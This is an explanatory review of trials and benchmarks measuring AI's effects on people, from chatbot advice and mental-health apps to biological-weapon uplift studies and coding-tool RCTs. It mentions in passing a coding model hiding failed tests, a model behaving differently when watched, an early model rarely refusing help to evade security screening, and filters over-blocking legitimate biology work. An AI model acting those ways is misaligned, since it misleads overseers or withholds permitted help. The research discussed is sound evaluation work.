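The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, has tracked what happens in people's lives after an AI gives them personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. In July 2025, each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group, about one person in nine, discussed hobbies and interests.

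The study randomly assigned the people seeking advice to eight versions of the chatbot. These varied in how strongly their instructions stressed safety, how concrete the advice was meant to be, and whether the model had personal information about the user. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, where advice also came up, the figure was 59.5%. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice. All these figures are self-reported.

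The advice rarely broke safety guidelines. A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, screened every message and made GPT-4o replace any that it flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the screen, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these messages.

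That rate may be too low, because it leaves out harmful advice that the screen missed. Agreement among the experts whose ratings trained the screen was only slight to fair. Participants never saw the flagged messages, so the trial's results apply to a chatbot with a safeguard that ordinary chatbots may lack.

The advice had no lasting benefit over the comparison conversations about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, which had lifted the hobby group's mood, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than that group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). People who followed the advice they got said equally often that it had made them feel better, whether it was about a problem or a hobby.

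In the Oxford and Kenyan studies, good advice lost much of its value because people didn't recognise it or act on it. In this study, most people said they had acted on the advice, but their well-being still did not measurably improve relative to the comparison group. A developer who took "users follow our advice" as evidence of benefit would have been misled.

The control group also prevents other mistakes. People who followed the advice had better well-being at follow-up than people who did not, but the same pattern appeared in the hobby group, so the difference alone is not evidence of a benefit. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Similarly, about 6–8% of participants got clinically worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, but the rate was much the same in every group, so it does not show that the advice caused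 harm.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot rule out that both kinds of conversation helped equally. Well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which makes a lasting effect of either kind less likely. The participants were members of the general public who each had one brief conversation, so the results are weak evidence about someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot every night, which is the situation OpenAI's October figures are meant to address.

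### Mental health chatbots and their comparators

Trials of chatbots built to improve mental health seem to contradict each other. Therabot, a chatbot that treats common mental disorders, did well in a trial with 210 adults who had significant symptoms. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited them through online advertisements and assigned them to either Therabot or a waiting list (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, according to Gallagher (2026) in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The waiting-list group therefore improved by more than 40% as much as the Therabot group.

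Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied a longer period. They offered Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), to half of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. The other half got access after six months. Over those six months, the offer improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, and women with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month. They also slept better and missed less work.

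Use of the app fell from 82% of the women in the first week to fewer than 10% at six months, but the benefits lasted. A company that judged the app by how many people still opened it would have considered it a failure. A second random assignment gave some women access for three months and others for six. The longer access raised use by 39% without any further benefit. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early and kept them up without the app.

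The third trial, the subject of Gallagher's article, found no benefit from Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. The researchers assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups either to Rosie or to a monthly children's book club. Twelve months later, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (95% interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Rosie also had no detectable effect on emergency department visits or check-ups after birth.

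| System | Who took part | Comparator | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o giving personal advice | UK general public | Chat about hobbies with GPT-4o | 2–3 weeks | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Therabot | US adults with significant symptoms | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Depression fell 3.7 points more |
| Mindsurf | Distressed women in Mexico | No app for six months | 6 months | Mental health 0.29 SD better |
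| Rosie | Pregnant women and new parents in the US | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No detectable difference |

Both trials that found a benefit compared the chatbot with not having it yet. Both that found none gave the control group something pleasant to do. This matters because the benefit of a chatbot over nothing is the sum of two parts:

benefit over nothing = benefit over another activity + benefit of that activity over nothing

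A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list measures the chatbot's total effect, including the effects of having someone or something to talk to, getting regular reminders, and expecting to improve. People on the waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they know help is coming. A trial with an active control group measures only the chatbot's benefit over the other activity, so if the control activity is a book club that lifts parents' spirits, the chatbot looks less useful.

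*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 147 people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. On the main depression scale, the therapy chatbot group did 0.47 SD better than the group with neither, and the ChatGPT group did 0.44 SD better. The therapy chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT was therefore only about 0.03 SD. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it reduced depression in a trial, but on this estimate a customer who already had ChatGPT would gain almost nothing. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage, and neither chatbot clearly beat no chatbot on the other three measures.

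Pooled results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD compared with little or no activity (95% interval 0.27 to 0.56). They had no reliable advantage over another conversational program, but that estimate comes from two comparisons, and its interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

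Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools ten studies of depression and finds an improvement of 0.40 SD, but its eight studies of anxiety show almost none (0.03 SD, with an interval from 0.15 better to 0.09 worse). The review of student trials did find an improvement in anxiety compared with inactive controls. This evidence is too uneven to support a claim as broad as "improves mental health."

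Comparators do not fully explain why the Rosie and Therabot trials had different results. Rosie's users started with a median depression score of 3 out of 27, so most had little room to improve, whereas Therabot's users had significant symptoms. The trials also differed in length.

Leaving out a comparison group is worse than choosing a debatable one. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a pilot with 28 mothers in which anxiety fell by a statistically significant 2.00 points among those given the chatbot. Anxiety also fell by 1.46 points among those given books, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

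The right comparator therefore depends on who is using the evidence. The Mexican trial's waiting list is a relevant comparison for a health ministry whose patients cannot get a therapist, but not for an insurer whose customers already confide in a free chatbot. As general chatbots spread, a waiting list becomes the wrong comparison for more people.

### ImpactBench

Trials like these take months, and developers release models faster than that. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) propose a quicker way to assess how models affect people. They turned expert opinion and 26 existing benchmarks into 809 measures of a model's behaviour, covering psychological, physical and social life. A model does well on learning, for example, if it guides a student's reasoning, and badly if it completes the work without teaching anything.

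For each measure, another AI model plays a teenage or adult user in a six-turn conversation with the model being tested. An AI judge then decides whether the desirable or harmful behaviour occurred. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. The judge agreed with the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3% of the cases they checked.

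The 53.1% means that the judge saw an unwanted behaviour in almost half of the simulated conversations designed to test for one. Because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often chatbots harm real users. The judge's agreement with experts shows that it recognises the behaviours, but not that the behaviours have the expected effects. By the definitions used here, ImpactBench provides task evidence, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must ultimately relate such behaviours to "validated human outcomes".

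To test whether ImpactBench scores predict effects on users, researchers could randomly assign people to models with different scores, follow them for several months, and measure outcomes such as loneliness, learning and sleep. If differences in score predicted differences in outcome across many pairs of models, the benchmark would be a useful surrogate for those outcomes. Researchers would need to check each area of life separately, since a score that predicts learning may not predict loneliness. They would also need to repeat the check once developers began training models to score well on the benchmark.

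The sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a large difference on a benchmark may correspond to a small difference in people's lives, or to none on some outcomes. The models in the trial behaved very differently, but three weeks of use changed social satisfaction by 0.20 SD and did not change emotional well-being.

Simulated users are another weakness, because they predicted real people's results poorly in the Oxford study. Researchers could test the simulation with little effort by comparing the simulated conversations with real ones on the same topics.

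Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to present ImpactBench's results as "nutrition labels" for AI. The comparison is apt, because a food label lists what a product contains, and researchers need separate studies to learn how those contents affect people. Until such studies exist for ImpactBench, its best use is to identify behaviours worth testing in a trial.

### Claims that assert only behaviour

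Many claims in alignment research need no outcome study, because they are about what a model does and not about what happens to its users. Examples include:

- The model endorses users' actions no more often than people do.
- The model gives the same answer to users with opposite political views.
- The model stops a task when an authorised person tells it to.
- The model reports the tests that its code failed.
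- The model behaves the same way whether or not it has been told that someone is watching.

By the two-deployments test, all of these are claims about outputs, though they can still be hard to establish.

Outcome evidence can be misleading for claims that an AI system protects or benefits its users. For example, a coding model might hide failed tests for months while programmers catch every bug before it reaches a customer. A study of customers would find no harm and would not detect that the model was hiding failures.

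## Claims about dangerous capabilities

Whether a model could help someone cause serious harm depends on the person as well as the model's outputs. An answer that is decisive for one reader might add nothing for another who could have found it in a textbook or lacks the skill to act on it. The claim therefore needs evidence of uplift, meaning that people can do more with the model than with a comparator such as web search.

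Much of the research concerns biological weapons. Until recently, developers could use benchmarks to help rule out this danger, because models scored below experts. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by a researcher who helped to run a later laboratory trial. However, high scores do not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help.

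### Why harm cannot be the endpoint

A trial of dangerous capabilities cannot use deaths as its endpoint (the result researchers set out to measure), as a trial of a medical tool can, because participants would have to try to kill people. People who want to commit mass murder also would not enrol in such a trial.

Waiting for real-world outcomes doesn't work either, because catastrophic outbreaks are too rare for anyone to detect a change in their rate in time to act on it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. At that rate, such an outbreak would happen about once in 330 years, or about once in 170 years if AI doubled the rate.

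Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe but call for similar skills. Like other surrogates, these tasks may not predict the real outcome, and in this case nobody can ever check by measuring that outcome. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests scoring how similar tasks are to each other and trusting a proxy only if it predicts performance on other safe tasks within a set range of similarity. Whether it also predicts performance on the dangerous task would still be a matter of judgement.

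Even a perfect proxy would cover only part of the risk:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × average chance that an attempt succeeds

Uplift studies address an attacker's chance of success, and usually only the technical part of it. They leave out whether the attacker could get materials and avoid detection, and whether AI would lead more people to try.

### Two studies of novices

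Two studies published in February 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps novices in biology. One tested people at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology questions and computing problems | Five laboratory tasks with low-risk materials |
| Comparator | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
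| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main measure | Correct answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task. Participants with AI could use several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

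The headline result that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. They still got more than four in five answers wrong, but the questions were hard. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in the Oxford study of medical advice.

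On one set of problems, AI gave no advantage: participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone working on those problems had received the main published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, part of the uplift on the other problems came from AI helping participants find the right source, and the uplift would have been smaller if the comparison group had been given better sources. The researchers also left out part of the instructions for these problems by mistake, so the result is only suggestive.

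*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models without safety filters. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without technical instruction. The scientists who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

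Success meant completing all three core tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it.

The results on partial progress leaned towards the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap on growing cells (69% against 55%). The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These step results aren't independent, because the same people appear at each step and an early lead tends to carry through to later ones. Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Progress is only a surrogate for finishing, however. People who got further might have succeeded with a few more months, or might have got stuck at the same final step.

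### What the laboratory result rules out

With so few successes, luck matters a great deal. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

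A large gain in percentage points is much less plausible. A simple calculation from the counts gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a gap of 22 points. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists among them were furthest off, expecting 40% and 30%.

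Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model estimated that the success rate for the three core tasks was 1.32 times as high with AI, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

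The trial supports the conclusion that AI models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to finish this work in eight weeks. It does not rule out that the models helped, and the combined analysis suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than not. The trial is also consistent with the study by Zhang and colleagues, because people can answer many more questions correctly at a computer without becoming much better at laboratory work.

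### How much uplift is too much?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

They recommend testing the AI alone as well, to show whether users contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. They also want researchers to decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

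When researchers find no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that they also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit set in advance. The interval in the laboratory trial ends at 2.62, so the trial would have supported a claim that uplift was below the limit if the limit had been fivefold, but not if it had been twofold. Whether the trial is reassuring or inconclusive therefore depends on how much extra risk people will accept, which is not a statistical question.

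The ratio can mislead when success is rare. Increases from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but they have very different consequences. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it may be chance. If 1% of unaided novices could do a task, a control group of 76 would contain no successes 47% of the time, and a single success with AI would then produce an infinite ratio.

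### Which people and which models?

Critics of the laboratory trial have questioned whether novices are the right people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. But there are many more novices than trained biologists.

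Which group matters more depends on numbers that no trial can supply. Suppose 100 novices would each attempt an attack with a 0.1% chance of success, and two trained people would each attempt one with a 10% chance. If AI tripled the novices' chances and raised the trained people's by half, it would add 0.2 expected successes among the novices and 0.1 among the trained people. With 20 novices instead of 100, it would add only 0.04 among the novices, and the trained people would be the greater concern.

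Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original data counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them finished, a success rate of 21% in the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate may have been as high as 41%.

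Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, including some consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a repeat of the trial, but it doesn't measure that uplift. Better answers to old questions are task evidence, and people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, but their earlier forecasts were too poor for this figure to settle how much uplift to expect.

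Writers disagree about how much protection practical inexperience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this protection. But Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that even working scientists get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere.

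Paid volunteers also differ from determined attackers. The volunteers worked four hours a day, could not study at home, and were not allowed to ask other people for help. Forty per cent of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. An attacker might persist for years or join a group. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants received a working laboratory and all the materials. These differences affect people with and without AI, so real uplift could be larger or smaller than the trial's estimate. According to the post for METR, nobody yet knows which.

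### Do hazard claims need less proof?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers and governments must either show that AI models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or introduce much stronger safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. Nobody applies the same rule to benefits and expects a hospital to buy an AI tool just because it cannot show that the tool is useless.

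A developer can reasonably add safeguards because a model scores well on biology benchmarks, without waiting for a trial. The usual justification is that an unnecessary safeguard inconveniences users and can be removed, whereas a missed danger could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waited for proof of danger would have none ready once it had that proof.

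This argument justifies taking precautions, but not concluding that the model is dangerous. A developer that adds safeguards because of benchmark scores can say that it could not rule out serious uplift. It should not say that the model enables novices to make weapons, because it has no evidence of that. The claim requires the same evidence whether people hope or fear that it is true.

By the same reasoning, a null trial alone does not justify removing safeguards. If AI made no difference, a trial like Active Site's would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds of success, the trial would still find none 64% of the time. After a null result, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%, by the same calculation as for a clean safety benchmark. If the alternative were a tripling,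 its chance would fall from 50% to about 22%. The forecasters were still right to take the trial into account. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

AI Consult's trial in Kenya had a similarly inconclusive result for patients, but it led to a different default because the risks differ. A clinic may lose a modest benefit by declining the tool, while a developer that removes its safeguards may expose the public to a catastrophe.

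A stronger objection is that safeguards also harm people. A filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks vaccine developers, and the patients who would have benefited from their work never find out. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because the filter was stopping too much legitimate work. The company still blocked riskier subjects such as virology.

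The case for a lower burden of proof depends on how severe and irreversible the harm is and how small the safeguard's drawbacks are, not on whether a claim is labelled a "hazard" or a "benefit". The case is strong for a narrow filter against help with mass-casualty weapons, but much weaker for a ban on all biology questions or for a minor harm. A developer can also reduce the drawbacks of caution by giving users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same model. Anyone can use the one with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the other.

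### How developers use uplift studies

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Many of these thresholds are uplift claims. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and a similar one from Anthropic about models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons. The companies test for uplift in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

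The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* placed the burden of proof on Anthropic. It could release a model with its standard safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise it needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the new version, it publishes risk reports that consider a model's capabilities and safeguards together.

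Developers judge dangerous capabilities from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held the second conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

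No trial can test some capability thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and those states will not take part in a study.

The result can also depend on which model is used for comparison. Before releasing its open model Beam, the developer Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, an open model that people could already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological threat, which were marked on 14 items based on experts' criteria for a workable plan. People using Beam scored lower than those using Kimi K3. This is relevant to whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but it does not show that either model is safe, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Always comparing a new model with the last one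 can also hide a large cumulative increase. If each of ten releases gives 10% more help than the one before, every increase looks minor, but the help rises to about 2.6 times its original level.

Most decisions about a particular release still rely on task evidence because trials are slow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how its testers ran benchmarks and checked the safeguards. They found that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading security screening, and OpenAI corrected this. The testers did not have time for an eight-week trial, and they could find this problem by reading outputs.

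Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post for METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers rely on in between. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running a new trial when the prediction passes a set level. Both proposals need bridging evidence from trials of several model generations, and a prediction could fail if a new model helps people in a new way.

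Relying on benchmarks between trials is also safer for models that run on a company's servers than for models that people can download. If a trial reveals a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on its hosted model that day, but a developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

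## Randomised trials of AI use

The choices designers make before anyone enrols mostly determine what a randomised trial can show. Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and no analysis could fix that after the trial ended.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for those choices, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Paskov and colleagues asked 16 people who had run or were running trials of language models what goes wrong in practice. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow them produce better evidence.

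### What to compare, and whom to randomise

A chain of clinics that wants to know whether an AI tool reduces treatment failures first has to decide what clinicians in the control group will use. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described control groups with basic internet search, other software or human experts to consult. Describing such a group only as "without AI" leaves out what it did have. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had code-completion software long before the AI assistant Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over those older tools.

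The guidelines recommend making the two conditions identical apart from the AI, for example by giving the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off. If clinicians with the tool also get a day's training, a fall in failures could come from the training. If clinics would buy the training with the tool, it makes sense to test the whole package, as long as nobody credits the result to the AI alone.

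Participants nearly always know whether they have AI, and this can affect the result. People without it may become discouraged, which makes the AI look better, or work harder to show they can do well without it, which makes the AI look worse. Researchers can at least hide who had AI from the people judging the results, by removing identifying details and shuffling the order of the work.

The next choice is whether to randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients gives the most information for a given number of patients, but a clinician who has read the tool's advice for one patient may remember it when treating a control patient. The two groups then receive more similar care, which makes the tool's effect look smaller than it is. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, although colleagues may still pass on the tool's advice to each other. Randomising clinics reduces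 it further, but a chain with 16 clinics would have only eight in each group, and one unusual clinic could sway the result.

### One main outcome

The guidelines recommend choosing one main outcome in advance, and the smallest change in it that would matter in practice. For the clinics, the outcome could be treatment failure, and the smallest change could be a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% of patients. The 2.0% is roughly the rate in AI Consult's control group.

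AI can change what a test measures. A programming test may measure knowledge of the language, logic and debugging as separate skills when people work alone, but only whether they finished the task when they use an AI assistant. Equal scores in the two groups would then not reflect equal skill. The guidelines also ask researchers to look for harms in the same way in both groups, including a loss of skill that appears only when people work without the tool again.

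### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true effect is a given size. For two equal groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.015, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small effect takes a very large number of patients.

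This assumes that patients are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers who randomise clinicians therefore need the correction that Kaur applied to similar prompts. They multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of patients per clinician and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar those patients' results are.

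The AI Consult trial analysed about 91 patients per clinician. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, and the clinics need about 20,500 patients per group. Designers have to estimate ρ before the trial, ideally from past records, and a poor estimate can make the planned sample much too small or too large.

| Fall in failures to detect | Patients per group if independent | With 91 patients per clinician, ρ = 0.01 | With 91 patients per clinician, ρ = 0.05 |
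|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 12,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 | 59,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 139,000 | 402,000 |

Each additional patient seen by the same clinician adds less information to a trial. However many patients a clinician sees, together they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent patients, or 100 if ρ is 0.01. AI Consult's trial had 103 clinicians, so on these assumptions its patients could never be equivalent to more than 10,300 independent patients. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% requires the equivalent of 21,600, so a trial with that many clinicians could not do it however long it ran. With 91 patients per clinician, it would need about 450 clinicians.

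The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.5% rather than 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, since early false alarms could mislead a young field. The clinics would then need about 34,800 patients per group. However, the guidelines allow a looser standard for large preregistered trials, and the clinics' trial would be one.

Many trials of AI are small. The studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The guidelines suggest assuming an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better basis for planning. Detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 100 people per group at the 5% significance level and 170 at the 0.5% level. A trial of the median size, with 55 people in each group, would detect that effect only about 55% of the time. When it did, the estimate would probably be too high,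 because only the larger estimates reach significance. Finding out whether AI helps one kind of user more than another takes roughly four times as many people as measuring the average effect.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, main outcome and analysis before collecting data. A trial that measures 12 outcomes in four subgroups allows 48 comparisons. Even if the AI had no effect on anything, about 2.4 of them would be significant at the 5% level on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 91%. A researcher who reported only that result would appear to have found a benefit.

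A public plan shows readers which comparison the researchers meant to make. Researchers can still run other analyses later, and these can suggest what to test next. One practitioner also proposed asking experts and decision-makers, before the trial starts, what each possible result would imply for the real world. This makes it harder for people to dismiss an unwelcome result as irrelevant afterwards.

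### When the model changes

Hosted AI models can change during a trial without notice. A cybersecurity practitioner reported that a model had begun refusing many more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available.

If an update reaches everyone at the same time during a trial, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result averages over two systems, as in the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone. Staggering the update across participants is worse because it mixes differences between versions with differences between people. A new public model can also change what the control group does. If clinicians without the tool start using a better free chatbot halfway through, the tool's measured advantage shrinks even though the tool hasn't changed.

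Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version of the model available throughout the trial, and can record its settings. But by the time the result is published, nobody may be using that version. Whether to fix the version depends on the claim being tested. A trial of "Version 3 reduces treatment failures" needs a fixed version, while "subscribing to this service reduces treatment failures" is about a product that changes, so a trial of that claim can reasonably allow updates.

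### People who do not follow their assignment

Patients in a drug trial cannot usually get the drug if they are in the control group. Participants in a trial of AI may only have to open a browser. Others have access to AI but hardly use it. Both reduce the measured effect:

effect of assignment = effect of use × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

If AI raises people's scores by 10 points, but only 80% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use it, the groups' average scores will differ by 6 points. Detecting a 6-point difference takes about 2.8 times as many people as detecting a 10-point difference.

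Practitioners suggested lending the control group restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating. Paying participants for good performance makes a trial more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Some practitioners remove people who broke the rules from the data, which can introduce a new bias. If the control participants who cheat are the ones who find the task hardest, removing them leaves an unusually able control group and makes the AI look less useful. The guidelines recommend intention-to-treat analysis as the main result. This keeps the comparison fair by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Researchers can then divide the 6-point difference in scores by the 60-percentage-point difference in use to recover the 10-point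 effect, provided that assignment affects scores only through use of the AI. This estimate applies to people whose use depended on their assignment, not to those who would have used AI anyway.

The analysis also has to account for clustering. In the clinics' trial, a researcher who treated the patients as independent would get confidence intervals that were too narrow, and would find a "significant" effect of a useless tool about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

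### METR's first trial of AI coding tools

METR's two trials of software developers followed much of this advice, and the second still ran into serious trouble.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 and randomly assigned tasks, rather than developers, to allow or forbid AI use. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. This design compares each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers do not obscure the result.

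In this trial, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A rough calculation from that interval suggests that, if AI had made no difference, a result at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. That meets the usual 5% standard but not the stricter one in the guidelines.

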